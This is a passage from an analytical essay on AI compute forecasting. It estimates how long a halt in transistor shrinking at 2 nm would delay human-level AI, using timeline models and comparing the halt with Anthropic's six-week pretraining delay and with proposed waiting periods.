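| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Training compute is roughly on course to reach the target. Epoch AI assumed it would grow fourfold a year and took Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example of the frontier. A year later, Grok 4 used about 12 times as much. If training compute grew fourfold a year from there, it would reach the target in late 2029. But the largest run of 2026 may have fallen behind that path. If it used close to the 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Astra's reported chips could perform in 90 days, training compute growing at the same rate would reach the target around the beginning of 2031.

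Data-centre construction has been much faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its central estimate was that total US capacity would grow by 50 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 21 gigawatts in 2026 alone. Epoch AI also expected power to run short before chips, but in 2026 chips seem to have run short first, partly because developers found ways to get power without relying on the grid.

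Its chip forecast assumed that data centre GPUs would use about 20% of leading-edge wafers, and it did not predict that wafers would be the main limit. AI already uses well over that share of 3 nm wafers. This makes the target easier to reach, but it leaves fewer wafers for AI companies to take from phone makers, so future growth will depend more on new factories.

The projection can also be used to estimate how much smaller transistors help when power is limited. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts in 2030, assuming that chips became four times as efficient after 2024. From the A100 to the B200, a better process accounted for about a third of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. If that share holds, stopping all shrinking in 2024 would have raised the requirement to about 9 gigawatts. Stopping after N2 would add less, because Nvidia's chips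 would still gain efficiency by moving from the 5 nm family to 3 nm and then to 2 nm.

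## How long would a halt at 2 nm delay human-level AI?

If chipmakers never put A16, A14 or any later process into production, they could still build more factories for 2 nm and older chips, and designers could still improve circuits, memory and packaging. The delay would depend on how much additional effective compute human-level AI needs, how fast effective compute is growing, and how much of that growth comes from smaller transistors.

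### How timeline models use computing power

Cotra used biological anchors to estimate how much computing human-level AI would require and when a developer could afford it. In 2023 Tom Davidson kept the same kind of requirement and added a feedback loop. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of these tasks, research speeds up, and effective compute grows faster still. Davidson's settings put AGI in 2040. With newer figures for computing and algorithms, the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

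In Davidson's model, a halt at 2 nm would slow hardware improvement, and AI systems doing hardware research could no longer speed up the shrinking of transistors. Those systems could still design better chips for existing processes.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replaced the biology with measurements of what AI systems can do. Its December 2025 model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. METR measures length by how long the task takes a person. The model extends this trend to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff, and then follows two further stages:

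- **Research taste.** AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. The project calls this a Superhuman AI Researcher, and it corresponds to the second test of human-level AI.
- **Self-improvement.** Automated research produces better AI, which does better research. Along the way the AI becomes at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is the third test.

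Chips affect this model through its forecast of how much computing power the leading developer will have. For the original scenario, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so the leader's computing power would grow about 3.4-fold a year. The December 2025 model assumed slower growth in the leader's computing power and staff, which pushed the date for superhuman coding back by about a year. Counting the computing power needed for experiments, which the earlier version had left out, added another year.

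Computing also matters after AI has taken over the research. In the model's median case, if research taste improved but computing and coding did not, each doubling in the speed of research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, though, each doubling took less time than the one before, even without more chips.

In August 2026 the project added two more ways to estimate when AI will replace programmers, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds programmers up. The uplift method is simple enough to do by hand. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives the estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters. He put uplift at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought an uplift of 20 would be enough to replace the coding staff. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months:

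log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of May 2028. The calculation does not include chips directly. Growth in computing is one cause of the five-month doubling time, so a halt would affect the date only by slowing the doublings.

The full model still leaves out the automation of hardware research. Its computing forecasts had not been updated since December 2025, although Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, had come to expect more investment. He thought that including automated hardware research would make it quite unlikely that the later stages would take more than five years. A halt would weaken that effect a little, but AI could still help build factories and design chips.

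### Forecasts for 2027 and the chip schedule

In November 2026 the project brought its dates forward sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that share amounts to a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive.

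Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when AI could replace the best human researchers:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
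| Extending Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now think AI will probably pass this test in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

If the 2027 forecast is right, a halt at 2 nm would come too late to affect the second test. The first Nvidia chips made on A16 are unlikely before late 2027, and developers would then need time to install them and train a model. An AI researcher that arrives in 2027 will therefore have been trained almost entirely on chips from N2 or earlier processes.

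The forecast is much less certain than the chip schedule. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and at the low end AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. Several of the methods also extrapolate from the same few months of one company's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

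Modelling choices have moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts by years, while plans for chip processes barely changed. With median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted superhuman coding in January 2027, and the project's December 2025 model predicted it in December 2031. This five-year change came mostly from corrections to the model, such as allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

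### Calculating the delay

A simpler calculation shows what a halt would do if human-level AI is further away. Let D be the distance to the target in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Let g be the yearly growth in effective compute, also in orders of magnitude, and s the part of g that comes from shrinking. The target takes D/g years with shrinking and D/(g − s) years without it, so

delay = D/(g − s) − D/g ≈ D × s/g²

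The approximation holds when s is small compared with g. Doubling the distance to the target doubles the delay. Growth has a larger effect because g is squared. If everything else slows enough to halve g, the same halt causes a delay about four times as long.

Epoch AI puts recent growth in training compute at 5-fold a year. With a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which gives a starting value for g of log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18. Higher utilisation plays only a small part, having risen about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures.

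Epoch AI measured a 49% yearly gain in price-performance, which contributes log₁₀ 1.49 ≈ 0.173 of this. If smaller transistors supply a third of that 0.173, their share of the efficiency gain from the A100 to the B200, then s ≈ 0.058, a 1.14-fold gain a year. This is probably an overestimate, because wafer prices are rising.

Two other trends suggest that training compute cannot keep growing 5-fold a year for long. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, are growing only 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, growth in total capacity will slow towards the same rate. If the compute used for a training run still grew 5-fold a year, its share of total capacity would then double every year.

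Developers have also been training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year, but would have grown only 3.2-fold a year if training runs had stayed the same length. On current trends, the largest runs would last a year by around March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. If developers then stop lengthening their runs, they lose that source of growth.

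The table gives the time to a target three orders of magnitude away. In the middle case, training compute follows chip sales. In the slow case, spending grows only 10% a year and algorithms improve 1.5-fold, while price-performance keeps growing 49%.

| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time with shrinking | Time without shrinking | Time with no gain in price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
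| Recent trends | 15× | 2.55 years | 2.68 years | 2.99 years |
| Training compute follows chip sales | 7.5× | 3.4 years | 3.7 years | 4.3 years |
| Slow spending and algorithms | 2.5× | 7.7 years | 9.0 years | 13.8 years |

On recent trends, the target would be delayed by about seven weeks if chips alone stopped shrinking at 2 nm, and by a little over five months if price-performance stopped improving altogether. In the slow case, these delays would be 16 months and six years.

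Seven weeks is an overestimate because it is calculated as if the loss began at once, but the first AI chips on A16 are still about a year or more away. If the halt has no effect until early 2028, the delay in the first case falls to about four weeks. In practice it would be even shorter, because new chips replace old ones gradually. The same slowdown of about 5% in the growth of effective compute would make Kokotajlo's August estimate for automated coding about a month later, if uplift grows in step with effective compute.

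A halt could cause a longer delay if electricity were scarce. For a developer with all the chips it wanted but a fixed power supply, energy efficiency would matter more than price. TSMC's plans imply that packages could become about 1.65 times as efficient by 2029, a gain of 18% a year. Setting s to 18% instead of 14% would lengthen the delays by about a quarter. But part of that gain comes from moving AI chips from 3 nm to 2 nm, which a halt at 2 nm would still allow.

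The least certain input is how much more training compute human-level AI would need. Three orders of magnitude is a round number, though it fits some of the earlier estimates. In the revised version of Davidson's model, full automation takes about 300 times the compute of the largest training run expected by the end of 2026, or 2.5 orders of magnitude more. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is about 5,000 times the compute of that run, or 3.7 orders of magnitude more. If the missing ability needs a different method, the gap can't be measured in compute, and better chips might save no time.

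### Would a slowdown make smaller transistors matter more?

People who expect the end of shrinking to hold AI back for many years usually also expect the other sources of growth to slow down. In her 2023 Asterisk essay *The Transistor Cliff*, Sarah Constantin argued that training runs already lasted for months and could hardly get longer, so developers needed faster chips or more of them. She expected transistors to stop shrinking by about 2030 because of random heat fluctuations in very short gates and the limits of printing with light. In her pessimistic scenario, peak chip speed rises a hundredfold by 2030 and then stays flat for a decade. If engineers stacked circuits in layers, it could instead rise 100,000-fold between 2022 and 2040.

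Constantin argued that buying more chips would not solve the problem because memory had fallen behind. DRAM bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while chip speed had grown 90,000-fold. In a six-month training run at 60% utilisation, moving data already took about two and a half months. If developers let that time at most double, she calculated, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. A model on the scale people then expected of GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040.

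Grok 4 passed Constantin's limit for 2040 in 2025, with about 25 times the training compute of GPT-4. Each chip in a data centre reads from its own memory, so buying more chips also adds memory bandwidth. Constantin knew that stacked memory was much faster than ordinary DRAM. She expected its price and heat to limit its use, but AI companies were willing to pay for it.

Her essay also contains evidence that a halt would matter less than people assume. The cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28 nm node, and has since risen, yet computing for AI has become much cheaper. If each new process makes transistors faster and more efficient but no cheaper, then a developer limited mainly by money loses less from a halt than the s in the calculation implies.

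In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, makes the stronger argument that funding cannot keep growing at its present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Natural text will run out at about the same time. Nesov estimates that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until around 2050.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, it increases about 3,000-fold in five years. If budgets then stop growing and only price-performance improves, by 49% a year, the next 3,000-fold increase takes 20 years. If a halt removes a third of that improvement on a logarithmic scale, the increase takes 30 years. Smaller transistors matter far more in this scenario than in any row of the table, because almost nothing else is adding computing power.

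The scenario depends on revenue. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, and the AI Futures forecasters expected it to keep growing 5- to 7-fold. The scenario's condition of commercial success may therefore be met before 2029, though the autumn's fall in chip shares shows investors have doubts. Nesov also suspected that training models to reason mostly brought out abilities they already had from pretraining. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make it harder to believe that such training adds little.

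Even if the slowdown comes, AI might reach human level first. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year until the end of 2029, and growth then drops to the slow case in the table. If human-level AI needs three orders of magnitude more effective compute, it would arrive in mid-2029, before the slowdown, and an end to shrinking would delay it by the same few weeks as before. If it needs five orders more, it would arrive in about 2033, and an end to shrinking would add 14 months, most of them from the slow years.

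### When algorithms depend on computing

The calculation so far treats algorithmic progress as independent of chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption. In their model, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the computing available for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The growth rate of algorithmic quality is proportional to E^λ/A^β, where A is algorithmic quality, E is experimental compute, and β and λ are positive constants. As A rises, new ideas become harder to find, so growth slows unless E rises fast enough to compensate. In the long run the two effects balance, and algorithmic quality grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

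Training compute and experimental compute have grown together, and the time horizon has grown steadily with them. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too.

They tested one part of this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms within each family. On a log-log plot, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute. The slope was about 0.45 in both families, so ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line fits well over about four orders of magnitude, but the data come from only two families and flatten slightly at the top. The test also cannot show that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because the algorithms within each family are fixed.

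Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing. Growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed to reach that level happens after growth has slowed. If the returns to computing diminish, as the flattening suggests they might, the delays get longer. Even AI that can complete week-long tasks half the time would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

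These delays come from slower spending. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the computation bought per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so a halt at 2 nm would add to them. Their proportional rule can also be applied to the cases in the table. On recent trends, shrinking supplies about 8% of the growth in training compute (0.058/0.70). If all progress slows by 8%, a target 2.55 years away moves to 2.78 years away, a delay of under three months. In the slow case, where spending grows by 10% a year, shrinking supplies 27% of the growth in compute, and the delay is almost three years. If price-performance stopped improving altogether in that case, the target would move from under 8 years away to about 40.

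The largest of these figures depend on leaving out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model rules out a software-only acceleration. In a version that counts human staff, halving the growth of computing slowed the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%, if the number of staff kept growing at its usual pace. The difference is small, but OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, and a company can add automated researchers much faster. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI labour has already begun to speed up progress. If that continues, the proportional rule will overstate the delay from slower hardware, at least until experiments become the bottleneck.

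### Why a six-week pause costs two or three days

A developer can also slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay in training the company's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to give staff time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

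In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model to estimate that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Its staff can keep using its chips to develop better methods during the six weeks, and its next AI model will benefit from what they find. Amodei was comparing the six weeks with the lead that one American developer has over another, which is rarely more than a few months, so the delay can use up much of a company's lead while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

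Waiting periods have a larger effect because they repeat with each new model. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days as a rule for all developers. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months.

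*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to look further ahead, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). A 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are more than twice as long as the wait because each new AI model starts contributing to the next one later. They are still short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

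A halt in chip processes works more like a waiting period than like Anthropic's pause, because its effect accumulates. The pause happens once and doesn't change the growth rate of computing afterwards. A halt causes almost no delay at first, but it slows growth for every developer for as long as it lasts. On recent trends, each year of the halt would set progress back by about 18 days (0.058/1.18 of a year), so it would take a little over two years to cause as much delay as stopping all AI research for six weeks. In the slow case, each year would set progress back by 54 days.

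The two also differ in how long recovery would take. Anthropic can resume training in January with the chips it already has and any that arrived in the meantime. If chipmakers stopped developing new processes and later resumed, they would probably need far longer to recover the lost ground, since TSMC estimates that a process takes five to seven years to go from development to full production.
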